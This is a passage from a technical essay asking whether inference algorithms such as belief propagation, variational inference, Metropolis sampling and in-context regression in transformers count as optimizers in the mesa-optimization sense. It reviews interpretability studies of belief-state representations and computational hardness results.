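One objection is that sum-product is an optimizer after all, because its answers are the best ones by a certain standard. Physics supplies the standard. Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss found a close connection between belief propagation and an approximate free energy that goes back to the physicist Hans Bethe. Let $b_a$ be the beliefs (proposed probabilities) about the variables in factor $f_a$, let $b_i$ be the beliefs about variable $i$, and let $d_i$ be the number of factors that contain $i$. The Bethe free energy is

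$$F = \sum_a \sum_{x_a} b_a(x_a) \ln \frac{b_a(x_a)}{f_a(x_a)} \;-\; \sum_i (d_i - 1) \sum_{x_i} b_i(x_i) \ln b_i(x_i)$$

On a tree, the exact marginals give the lowest value of any consistent set of beliefs. In the delivery model, that value is 0. Beliefs that set the probability of a delivery to 0.5, and are otherwise correct, give a value of about 0.02.

On a graph with loops, a program can still run the message updates repeatedly, but they may not settle. If they reach a fixed point, where another round changes nothing, the beliefs there are a stationary point of the Bethe free energy. At a stationary point, small changes to the beliefs leave the free energy unchanged to first order, as at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill or on a mountain pass. This result is useful because it gives the answers a meaning when the routine is no longer exact. Aji and McEliece recast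 it in terms of their distributive law.

But the theorem is only about where the routine stops. The message updates never compute the Bethe free energy $F$, compare two values of it or reject a change that would raise it. Almost any calculation has an objective in the sense that its result minimizes some function. The sum of 2 and 3, for example, is the number $x$ that minimizes $(x - 2 - 3)^2$, but adding is not a search. The 2019 definition depends on whether the algorithm evaluates the score, or the direction in which the score improves, and uses the result to decide what to keep. A program that adjusted the beliefs and kept each adjustment that lowered $F$ would be an optimizer, even if it reached the same beliefs as message passing.

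The objection is right about variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the member $q$ closest to the true posterior $p$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, which is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are identical.

Suppose a program may only use distributions $q$ in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. The true model gives probability 0 to a van without a delivery, so the divergence is infinite for any $q$ that gives it more. To keep the divergence finite, $q$ must either make a delivery certain or give probability 0 to the neighbour seeing a van. The best $q$ of the first kind has the neighbour seeing the van half the time, and its divergence is 0.51. The best of the second kind puts the chance of a delivery at 0.43, and its divergence is 0.36. The second is the better approximation by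 this measure, although 0.43 is further from the true 0.6 than 0.5 would be. A program that started with a $q$ of the first kind and made only small improvements would get stuck at 0.51.

This is ranking by an explicit score, with the usual problems of search, and variational inference is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Millidge's example of direct optimization was a procedure of this kind. The line between evaluating an objective and merely having one is less sharp than the two extreme cases suggest. Some variational programs update one variable at a time, using a formula that sets it directly to its best value given the others, and never need to compute the divergence. Their code looks much like message passing. Sourbut's doubt about the least-squares formula applies to each of these updates.

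Variational inference does search, but its candidates are descriptions of the world, and their score depends only on the model and the data. A better search would bring the estimate closer to the true posterior. The score does not depend on what the shopkeeper does after hearing the estimate, so a more powerful search would not take that into account either.

### Do trained networks learn message passing?

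A programmer wrote the routines above, and whether training finds anything similar is an empirical question. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) studied it on trees in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They generated each sequence from a root symbol, which produced two child symbols according to a table of probabilities. Each child then produced two more in the same way, and so on for four generations. A transformer saw the sixteen symbols in the last generation and had to predict the root or a hidden symbol. They compared its output with the exact marginals from belief propagation.

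The network's outputs closely matched those of belief propagation, even though each training example gave one correct symbol and no probabilities. This is not very surprising, because the logarithmic penalty used in training is lowest on average when the network predicts the true probabilities. Garnier-Brun and colleagues then removed some of the long-range correlations from the training sequences and tested the network on sequences that still had them. Its accuracy equalled that of a belief propagation program that also wrongly assumed those correlations were absent. This is stronger evidence than the match on familiar inputs, which many procedures could produce, because few would err to the same extent on unfamiliar ones. The attention patterns, which show how much each position draws on the others, also followed the levels of the tree from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that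 the network plausibly implements belief propagation, but they did not trace the algorithm through its weights.

A transformer can implement belief propagation. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives explicit weights with which, according to its theorem, one forward pass performs one exact round of the algorithm on any graph whose factors each link two variables. On a tree, the number of passes needed for exact answers depends on the length of the longest path. But a person chose these weights, so the theorem doesn't show that training would find them.

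### Filtering along a chain

Most experiments on learned inference use a simpler graph, the chain. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each step emits a symbol. An observer sees only the symbols. Filtering means computing the probability of each possible current state from the symbols so far, and it is message passing in one direction along the chain. Researchers in this area call these probabilities the belief state.

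One such model, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. In one version, the model stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. Before the first letter, each state has probability one third. After an A, the belief is 0.6 for the state whose letter is A and 0.2 for each of the others.

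Now a second A arrives. The program first allows for a possible move, which gives the A state 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.48 and the others 0.26 each. It multiplies these by the chance that each state emits an A, which gives 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052, and rescales them to about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. If $\eta$ is the old belief as a row of numbers, $T^{(x)}$ the table of probabilities of moving between each pair of states while emitting symbol $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the rule is

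$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The belief state often contains more than the next prediction requires. Another process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that a random digit comes next, while one who sees "10" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. In both situations the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certainly 0 if the observer saw "01", and is 1 with probability 0.75 if the observer saw "10". A predictor that treated the two situations alike would predict that later digit less accurately.

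### Belief states in a transformer's activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next letter keeps track of the belief state. They trained one on Mess3 sequences. According to Shai's forum post of the same name, it had four layers with four attention heads each. At every position in a sequence, a transformer carries a list of numbers (64 in this one) from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. This list is called the residual stream.

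The experimenters knew the correct belief state for every input. They used ordinary linear regression to fit a linear probe, which is a fixed weighted sum of the 64 numbers, to each of the three probabilities. For Mess3, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the probes' outputs formed nearly the same pattern. When the experimenters shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it also appeared on inputs that were not used to fit the probes.

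In Mess3 the belief state and the next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so the fit could have come from those probabilities. A second process separates the two because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-bit prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third that indicates whether they differ. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the read-outs for different belief states with the distances between the true belief states and found an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. The $R^2$ was only 0.31 when they compared the read-out distances with the distances between next-bit predictions. The network had kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next bit, though the experimenters could recover them only by combining the activations of all the layers.

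They say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also cite a network with hand-set weights that predicts the two-bits process perfectly but has no linear representation of the beliefs. A network can therefore predict well without passing the probe test, and failing the test would not prove that it keeps no beliefs.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests why the activations have this shape. Two contexts with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions, so a geometry of beliefs is also a geometry of expected futures. The hidden states themselves are partly a matter of description, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) gives the example of a process whose smallest generator uses the mathematics of quantum states,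 although the computers running the networks were not physically quantum. Activations from a transformer and from a recurrent network fitted the beliefs for that generator better than those for an ordinary approximation that remembers three symbols. Saying that a network has beliefs about a particular set of hidden states therefore means only that its activations match one compact way of organizing the predictions.

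### How attention changes the update

The filtering rule is recursive, since each belief is computed from the previous one. A transformer without loops cannot apply such a rule letter by letter over a long sequence, the same difficulty that critics raised about search. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer overcomes this difficulty on Mess3.

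They found that attention handles all the earlier letters at once. It starts from the belief before any evidence and adds a correction for each letter, calculated without regard to the others. Each step further back multiplies a letter's correction by $1 - 3x$, where $x$ is the chance of moving to any particular other state. In the version above, $x$ is 0.15, so the multiplier is 0.55.

This sum approximates exact filtering. After two As, it gives the A state a probability of 0.75, while exact filtering gives 0.73. After a very long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, while exact filtering levels off at 0.82. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then adjusts these approximate beliefs to nearly match the exact ones.

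The theory also made a testable prediction. If $x$ is more than a third, the state usually changes at each step, so an A is evidence that the *next* state will be a different one. The multiplier $1 - 3x$ is then negative, but attention weights cannot be. A network with one attention head should therefore do badly, while a network with two could use one head to add corrections and the other to subtract them. The results matched the prediction in both cases.

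This is better evidence about the algorithm than a probe can provide, because it comes from the weights and attention patterns. No step in the account generates alternatives or chooses among them. But the account is incomplete. The additive formula fits best when the letters are only moderately informative, and the bending step lacks a full mathematical description. Piotrowski and colleagues also studied only small networks and this one family of processes.

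### From reading beliefs to changing them

A probe may recover information that the network never uses, so the direct test is to change the supposed belief and see whether the prediction changes to match. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a transformer trained on the joint output of two "agents", which were simple random automata with a memory and no goals. Each agent's output was the other's input. The transformer kept a separate belief about each agent, and linear probes recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. If one belief ranges over three states and the other over six, representing them separately takes 7 numbers instead of the 17 needed for a joint belief.

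The experimenters then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's prediction and the one that exact inference gives for the altered beliefs. Partial edits led to intermediate predictions. But they report that they could not steer every process they tried in this way.

Large language models give weaker but broader evidence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models had no training on these processes and had to pick up the pattern from the string. Late in each string, linear probes recovered the correct belief state with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.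 When the experimenters wrote a different belief into the later layers, the models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Writing in a random belief did not move them towards the same target.

A high probe score does not by itself show that a network tracks beliefs. As a control, Balcells and colleagues used strings in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before, and tested whether probes could recover the beliefs that the full process would have implied given the last few letters. The probes did surprisingly well for three of the four families of process examined in detail, even though tracking those beliefs would not have helped predict the control strings. If a network keeps a rich enough record of recent letters, a regression can use it to reconstruct something like a belief that the network may never have computed. In most cases, strings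 from the full process still gave higher scores, and the size of the difference agreed with the theory.

The predictions were also good but not optimal. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Editing a belief also changes the next-letter probabilities, because the belief determines them. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

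A linear read-out can also fail to distinguish summing from maximizing. After two As in the Mess3 example, the max-product version of the chain routine, rescaled to add up to one, gives the A state 0.82, while filtering gives it 0.73. The two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a read-out that fits one well may also fit the other fairly well. An experimenter would have to compare both on sequences where they diverge.

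A probe also cannot show what a network uses a belief for. A robot that chooses moves without a clear view of its surroundings needs probabilities for where it is, and a probe would find them in its network just as it does in a predictor. A fixed table of numbers is enough to turn the belief into next-letter probabilities in the hidden Markov experiments, but the robot needs a further step to turn its belief into a move. That step might compare moves by their expected results.

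## Sampling from a posterior

Message passing gives exact answers only on trees. For other models, the usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior instead of calculating it. If a program draws 10,000 hypotheses about a coin and 3,900 of them are "loaded", it estimates the probability of "loaded" at 0.39. The Metropolis algorithm, the classic way to draw such samples, proposes candidates and compares their scores, so its code looks much more like a search than message-passing code does.

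### The Metropolis algorithm

*Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953) describes how to compute properties such as the pressure of a substance with several hundred interacting particles. Each property is an average over all possible arrangements of the particles, weighted by $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy of the arrangement, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a physical constant. One could place the particles at random many times and take a weighted average, but when the particles are tightly packed, nearly every random arrangement has negligible weight. Metropolis and colleagues instead generated arrangements with probabilities proportional to their weights and took a plain average.

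The same method works for hypotheses if the weight of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood. The program starts from any hypothesis and repeats three steps:

1. It proposes another hypothesis at random. The chance of proposing B from A must equal the chance of proposing A from B.
2. It divides the weight of the proposed hypothesis by the weight of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to the proposal. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and stays put if it doesn't move.
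3. It records the hypothesis it is now at, even if that is the one it was at before.

The program moves from $h$ to $h'$ with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{w(h')}{w(h)}\right)$, where $w$ is the weight. The posterior is the weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and this sum cancels in the ratio. The method's main advantage is that the program never has to compute this sum, which usually makes exact inference impractical.

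Suppose three hypotheses, A, B and C, have posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in each round the program proposes one of the two it is not currently on, with equal chance. From A, it proposes B half the time and accepts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it moves to B in 30% of rounds. From B, it proposes A half the time and always accepts, so it moves to A in 50% of rounds.

If 1,000 copies of the program are running, with 500 at A, 300 at B and 200 at C, then in the next round an average of 150 copies move from A to B (30% of 500) and 150 move from B to A (50% of 300). Between each of the other pairs, 100 copies move each way. The proportions therefore stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there were 600 copies at A and 200 at B, 180 would move from A to B and only 100 back, which would reduce the excess at A. Metropolis and colleagues used this argument to prove the general result. If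 a copy can eventually get from any state to any other, and the moves between each pair correct an imbalance, the copies must approach the target proportions. A single copy that runs for long enough visits the hypotheses in the same proportions.

The program must record the current hypothesis again after each rejection, because A's higher probability shows up in the record largely as repeated entries made while the program stays at A. If the program recorded a hypothesis only on arriving at it, A and B would each make up about 36% of the record and C about 29%.

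The proof doesn't establish how long the program must run. Metropolis and colleagues simulated 224 hard discs on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos, and each point on their pressure curve took four to five hours. They noted that proposed moves that are too large or too small slow the program down, because it rejects most large moves and small ones hardly change the arrangement.

### What the comparison is for

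A sampler ranks candidates, since it scores two hypotheses and favors the higher one. A program that climbs towards the best hypothesis could use almost the same code, except that it would reject every proposal with a lower score. In the example, it would reach A within a few rounds and stay there.

The sampler repeatedly leaves A, the best hypothesis, and spends half its time at B and C. This is correct behavior, because the fraction of time it spends at each hypothesis is its estimate of that hypothesis's posterior probability. By the standard of *Selection vs Control*, a sampler isn't a typical selection process, because its visits to poor hypotheses are part of its result.

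It is debatable whether the sampler meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer. It evaluates an explicit score and favours elements that score high. But it isn't designed to end with the highest-scoring element, and visiting A more than half the time would be an error. Finding a step in a network that compares hypotheses and accepts or rejects them therefore wouldn't be enough to identify an optimizer. One would also have to know how the network treats the worse candidates.

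### Temperature and annealing

In the original physical setting, the temperature determines how much more often the sampler visits low-energy states than high-energy ones. Raising every hypothesis's weight to a power $\beta$ before comparing them has the same effect, with a larger $\beta$ corresponding to a lower temperature. With $\beta = 1$, the sampler visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. With $\beta = 0$, all weights are equal, so the evidence has no effect on which hypotheses it visits.

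With $\beta = 10$, the three weights become $0.5^{10}$, $0.3^{10}$ and $0.2^{10}$:

| Hypothesis | Share of visits at β = 1 | Share of visits at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99.4% |
| B | 30% | 0.6% |
| C | 20% | 0.01% |

At this setting, the program accepts a proposed move from A to B only about 0.6% of the time. Changing a single number in the code has made it an optimizer over hypotheses, for the same reason that max-product is one. Simulated annealing, which Demski uses as his model of selection, raises $\beta$ gradually, so the program first moves about freely and later settles on a high-scoring candidate.

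As with sum-product and max-product, a preference for short programs doesn't favour either setting, but training on prediction favours the one that outputs the true probabilities. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the logarithmic penalty from the drawer example averages 1.03 for a network that outputs them and 3.37 for one that outputs the $\beta = 10$ column, because the second network's penalty is large whenever B or C is true.

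A nearly certain answer does not by itself show annealing, though. Talwar (2019), in *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization*, notes that in some Bayesian problems the exponent corresponds to the number of observations. Suppose the three hypotheses started with equal priors and one batch of data produced posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ten batches that each favoured A to the same degree would produce the $\beta = 10$ column as the correct posterior. Someone would therefore need to know how much evidence there was, as well as the output, before calling the program overconfident.

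### Where sampling is easier than optimization

A good sampler need not contain a good optimizer. The sampler in the three-hypothesis example nearly does, because one could run it and keep the highest-scoring hypothesis it visits. But this method fails when the best hypothesis has only a tiny share of the total probability, because a correct sampler will almost never visit it.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* that the difference can be very large. They considered hypotheses described by $d$ continuous numbers, with a posterior proportional to $e^{-U}$, so a lower $U$ means a higher probability. $U$ is then like a landscape with the most probable hypothesis at its lowest point. They mainly assumed that this landscape is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most $L$, and that it curves upwards like a bowl outside a ball of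 radius $R$. Inside the ball, it can have many separate valleys.

Their sampler, the Langevin algorithm, takes a step downhill and then adds random noise. Without the noise, it would be gradient descent. A second version adds the Metropolis accept-or-reject step. They showed that both versions get close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows polynomially with $d$ (for example, as $d$ or $d^3$ rather than $2^d$), provided that $LR^2$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $d$. For some landscapes in the same class, however, every algorithm that finds the lowest point by querying heights and slopes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $d$.

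Talwar gave a simpler example of the same phenomenon, using a landscape over a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The landscape's height changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, so no two heights differ by more than 2. A program can draw points uniformly from the ball and accept each with a probability that depends on its height. With the exponent at 1, it needs fewer than eight tries on average to get an exact sample, whatever the number of dimensions.

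Suppose the landscape is flat except for one dent, 0.1 in radius and depth, at an unknown place. In 20 dimensions, the dent takes up at most about $10^{-20}$ of the ball. By Talwar's theorem, an algorithm with fewer than $5^{20}$ queries, or about 95 trillion, will almost certainly miss it. The sampler will almost certainly miss it too, but this hardly matters because the dent contains almost none of the total probability. Points inside it are at most about 10% more probable than points outside, which is far too little to make up for its tiny volume.

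Ma and colleagues' guarantee for the simpler sampler includes a factor of $e^{32LR^2}$, which is about 80 trillion when $LR^2 = 1$, so it describes how the number of queries grows but doesn't give a realistic estimate of that number. The sampler needed far fewer queries in their experiments, which fitted mixtures of bell curves to artificial data. In 32 dimensions it converged within 1,500 queries, while expectation-maximization, a popular optimization method, needed too many to measure at only ten dimensions. Sampling's advantage also depends on the shape of the landscape. Gradient descent is faster when the landscape is a single bowl, and optimization is also faster once $R$ is as large as $d$.

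Lowering the temperature doesn't turn the sampler into a fast optimizer. To get a sample near the lowest point, the exponent has to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, and Ma and colleagues show that the sampler's running time then becomes exponential. Talwar describes easy sampling as mainly a high-temperature or "low signal" phenomenon.

Optimization can also be easy when sampling is hard. Talwar constructs such a problem from closed routes on a network of roads, adding a separate loop that is easy to find and guaranteed to be among the longest routes. An optimizer can just return this loop, but a low-temperature sampler has to return it with the correct frequency. That frequency depends on whether the rest of the road network contains an astronomical number of equally long routes or none, which is very hard to decide. So neither task is a version of the other in general, and a neural network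 that is good at one need not be good at the other.

### Where inference requires finding something

These results show that some posteriors can be sampled without finding the best hypothesis, but others cannot. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A belief network is a graph, like the delivery model, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

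Approximate inference is also hard in the worst case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is widely believed, then no fast algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 on every network. This is a very weak standard, because a program that always answers "0.5" is never off by more than 0.5.

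A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose someone picks a string of 20 bits at random, so each of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ strings has the same prior probability. We then learn that the string satisfies every condition in a list, called a formula, with conditions such as "bit 1 is 1, or bit 5 is 0, or bit 9 is 1". Exactly one string satisfies the formula. The task is to find the probability, given this information, that the first bit is 1.

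The posterior gives probability 1 to the single solution and 0 to every other string, so the probability that the first bit is 1 equals the solution's first bit. The same holds for the other bits, so the 20 probabilities together give the whole solution. Rough estimates are enough, as long as each is on the correct side of 0.5. Any procedure that reliably produces such estimates can therefore solve the formula, whether or not its designer thought of it as a solver.

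The methods described so far all have trouble here. Drawing strings from the prior until one satisfies the formula takes about a million draws on average. The weights can't guide the Metropolis algorithm because all but one of the strings have weight zero. A programmer could score strings by how many conditions they violate and gradually lower the temperature, but that is simulated annealing, an ordinary search method. Message passing isn't exact because the conditions share bits and create loops.

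A program could also go through all 1,048,576 strings and add up their weights, using the posterior formula from the first section. It would never pick a best string, but because only one string has a nonzero weight, adding up the weights amounts to finding the solution. With 100 bits there would be about $10^{30}$ strings, and the program would need a cleverer method, such as a search that fixes a few bits, works out what follows and backs up after a contradiction.

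Some formulas of this kind can be solved without a search. If each condition only requires two particular bits to be equal or different, a program can fix one bit and work out all those connected to it without trying alternatives. But a procedure that has to handle every possible formula can't count on the conditions being this simple, so it must contain a search or something that takes as much computation. Generality is therefore a reason to expect search, whether or not the answers are plans.

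Finding only the most probable complete explanation, instead of the full posterior, is also NP-hard in general. Solomon Shimony proved this in 1994 in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*.

### Why hardness doesn't reveal what a network has learned

The theorems concern procedures that succeed on every case. A trained network may fail on the hard cases, so it need not have learned to search, even if it was trained on many inference problems.

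Failing to solve hard questions can add very little to a network's average training penalty. A network that answers 0.5 for the 20-bit formula has a logarithmic penalty of about 0.69 on that question, while a perfect solver has none. If one in a thousand training questions is of this kind, solving all of them would lower the average penalty by only about 0.0007. Gradient descent may reduce the penalty more by improving answers to other questions, or may be unable to build a solver in small steps, as with the search algorithms discussed earlier.

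If no fast algorithm handles every case, no fast search does either. A transformer does a fixed amount of work in a single pass for an input of a given length, so it must fail on some sufficiently large problems, whatever algorithm it has learned. We therefore can't tell from the hardness theorems whether a network that answers quickly is searching imperfectly or using imperfect shortcuts.

Many practical problems are also much easier than the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that Cooper's result applies when neither the network nor the choice of observed variables is restricted, and that some classes of network have faster exact algorithms. Trees are the simplest example. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) mentions another class, networks with no conditional probabilities too close to 0 or 1, for which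 Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method. The 20-bit problem isn't in this class, because each string either certainly satisfies the formula or certainly doesn't.

Suppose instead that the report that the string satisfies the formula comes from a witness who gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Almost every string fails the formula, so even with this low error rate the report is far more likely to be false than true. The posterior probability of the solution is only about nine in a million, and the probability that any given bit is 1 stays within about 0.000005 of 0.5. A network that ignores the formula and answers "0.5" is now almost exactly right. But if ten independent witnesses make the same report, the odds in favour of the solution are about 3,300 to 1, and the network has to find it. How much a network needs to search therefore depends on the strength of the evidence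 as well as the variety of the questions.

A network can answer apparently hard questions correctly by using a shortcut. The easiest way to produce training examples is to choose the solution first and then write random conditions that it satisfies. Suppose each condition specifies values for three bits and is satisfied if at least one of them matches. The solution then satisfies seven of the eight possible combinations of values, and in four of those seven, the value specified for a given bit matches the solution. A network could therefore guess each bit by taking the value that the conditions specify most often. For a bit that appears in 15 conditions, this guess is right about 71% of the time, without any search. To show that a network searches, an experimenter would have to rule out such regularities and examine the computation itself.

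Programmers have long distinguished, similarly, between the worst case and the cases they usually meet. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) accepts both hardness results but argues that they don't invalidate work on faster inference. Its method identifies the parts of a belief network that are hardest for a sampler and breaks them into easier pieces. A trained network might likewise handle most of a problem with rules that need little computation and use search only for the small remainder, or not at all.

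The argument from hardness therefore assumes that training includes many hard problems with strong evidence, that shortcuts don't work on them, and that the network still answers them well. Under those conditions, the network must be doing something that takes about as much computation as search, and generality does lead to search over hypotheses.

### What would turn the hypotheses into actions

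In the 20-bit problem, as in variational inference, the score does not depend on what happens when someone reads the answer. A better solver finds the string sooner or solves longer formulas, but it still cannot raise its score by tailoring its answer to the reader's reaction.

The distinction can be less obvious when the hypotheses describe actions. Suppose the 20 bits record left and right turns in a maze, and the formula is true only if the turns lead to the exit. Given that a walker got out, the solver infers which turns the walker took. Someone still inside could follow the same turns to get out. The solver's computation is the same in both cases, and the string becomes a plan only when a person or another part of the system uses it to decide where to go.

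This makes hard inference more relevant to safety than the coin and delivery examples suggest. A network that has learned to solve such formulas already has the part of a planner that takes the most computation, and it might need little more to produce plans. But the hardness theorems establish only a search over hypotheses, and it is a separate premise that something in the system also chooses outputs by their predicted results.

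## Transformers that learn regression from examples

Fitting a line to noisy points is an easy inference problem, because a short formula gives the exact posterior. No part of it is as hard as the 20-bit puzzle. Yet researchers have reported finding an optimizer inside transformers trained on this task, and they describe it using the 2019 paper's term, "mesa-optimization".

The task is a simplified version of what researchers call in-context learning in language models. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of GPT-3, which can translate "chien" as "dog" when its prompt includes the translations of "maison" as "house" and "chat" as "cat". In-context learning is hard to study in a language model because the same task may have appeared in the model's training text.

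Garg and colleagues therefore replaced words with numbers. For each training sequence, a program picked a random function and computed its value y for several random inputs x. The transformer received the pairs one at a time and had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Training adjusted the weights over millions of functions. The researchers then fixed the weights and tested the transformer on new functions.

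### One slope and two ways to compute it

Suppose each function is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, plus some noise. The slope $w$ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The transformer receives the points (1, 2) and (2, 3). If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ that of the prior, the posterior for the slope is another bell curve, with

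$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

The products of the coordinates add up to 2 + 6 = 8. The squares of the inputs add up to 5, and adding the ratio of the variances, which is 1, gives 6. The posterior mean is 8/6, or about 1.33, and the variance is 1/6. If the next x is 3, the best prediction is 4. Ordinary least squares does not use the prior and gives 8/5 = 1.6. Statisticians call the version with the extra term in the denominator ridge regression.

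Gradient descent reaches the same slope by another route. The error that it has to lower here has two terms for the fit and one for the prior:

$$J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Its gradient is $6w - 8$, or −8 at $w = 0$. With a learning rate (step size) of 1/6, a single step from zero gives $w = 8/6$, which is exactly the posterior mean.

Someone who sees only the prediction, 4, cannot tell whether the network evaluated a formula or took a step of an optimizer. A second dataset might distinguish the two. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 4), the formula gives 14/11, or about 1.27, while a step with the same learning rate gives 14/6, or about 2.33. But a network could set its learning rate from the data, at one divided by the curvature of the error. The two methods would then agree on every dataset, because they would do the same arithmetic.

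### How well the transformers did

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on functions with 20 inputs and no noise. They scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares reaches zero error after 20. Memorization cannot explain the transformer's accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

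The transformer also worked on several kinds of unfamiliar input. When the examples carried no information relevant to the new x, it correctly predicted a value close to zero. When the examples all came from one region and the new x from another, its predictions stayed close to those of least squares, whereas copying the nearest example would have worked badly. It generalized less well to inputs three times the usual size, where its error after 40 examples was 0.58.

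*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), from the same year, compared a trained transformer with several textbook methods on functions with eight inputs. Without noise, the transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many functions fit the data perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched the one with the smallest weights, which is the most probable under the bell-curve prior. The experimenters then added noise, varying its strength and the spread of the prior. For every combination, the ridge formula that best described the network was the one with $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in the denominator, so the network had learned to weight the data against the prior as the posterior mean requires.

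Training on squared error rewards a network for predicting the posterior mean, because that prediction has the lowest expected squared error. The training does not require the network to compute the posterior variance, so a network could have learned to output the 8/6 in the example without ever representing the 1/6.

The textbook method that a network most resembled also depended on the network's size. Single-layer networks were closest to one step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

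### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Researchers could study how a simplified transformer computes its answers, as well as the answers themselves. An attention layer lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. It computes the similarity between two positions by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products, then uses this similarity to weight what passes between them. Standard transformers first apply softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) removed softmax, which gave what they call linear attention.

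They proved that one such layer can perform one step of gradient descent on squared error. In the slope example, the new input is 3, so its similarity is 3 × 1 = 3 to the first input and 3 × 2 = 6 to the second. The layer multiplies each similarity by the matching y and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 24. If its weights include a factor of 1/6, the output is 4. This is the prediction after the gradient step, although the layer never calculates the slope, 8/6.

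Training produced this solution. von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on noise-free problems with ten inputs and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. The two made almost identical predictions and got worse in the same way on inputs from a wider range than in training. After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with the hand-constructed ones without raising the error. This test is the strongest because it compares the weights and not only the predictions.

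One layer of linear attention can do little more than form weighted sums, and later proofs show that no setting of its weights does better than a gradient step. So training didn't select gradient descent from a range of algorithms that the layer could have run.

Calling a calculation "gradient descent" also adds less than it seems to, because the same calculation can have a simpler description. Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with simple methods, including one that estimates the function's weights by averaging the products of x and y. This is the same calculation as one gradient step from zero on the average squared error, with a learning rate of 1. They described it as averaging and found that it performed far worse than the transformer.

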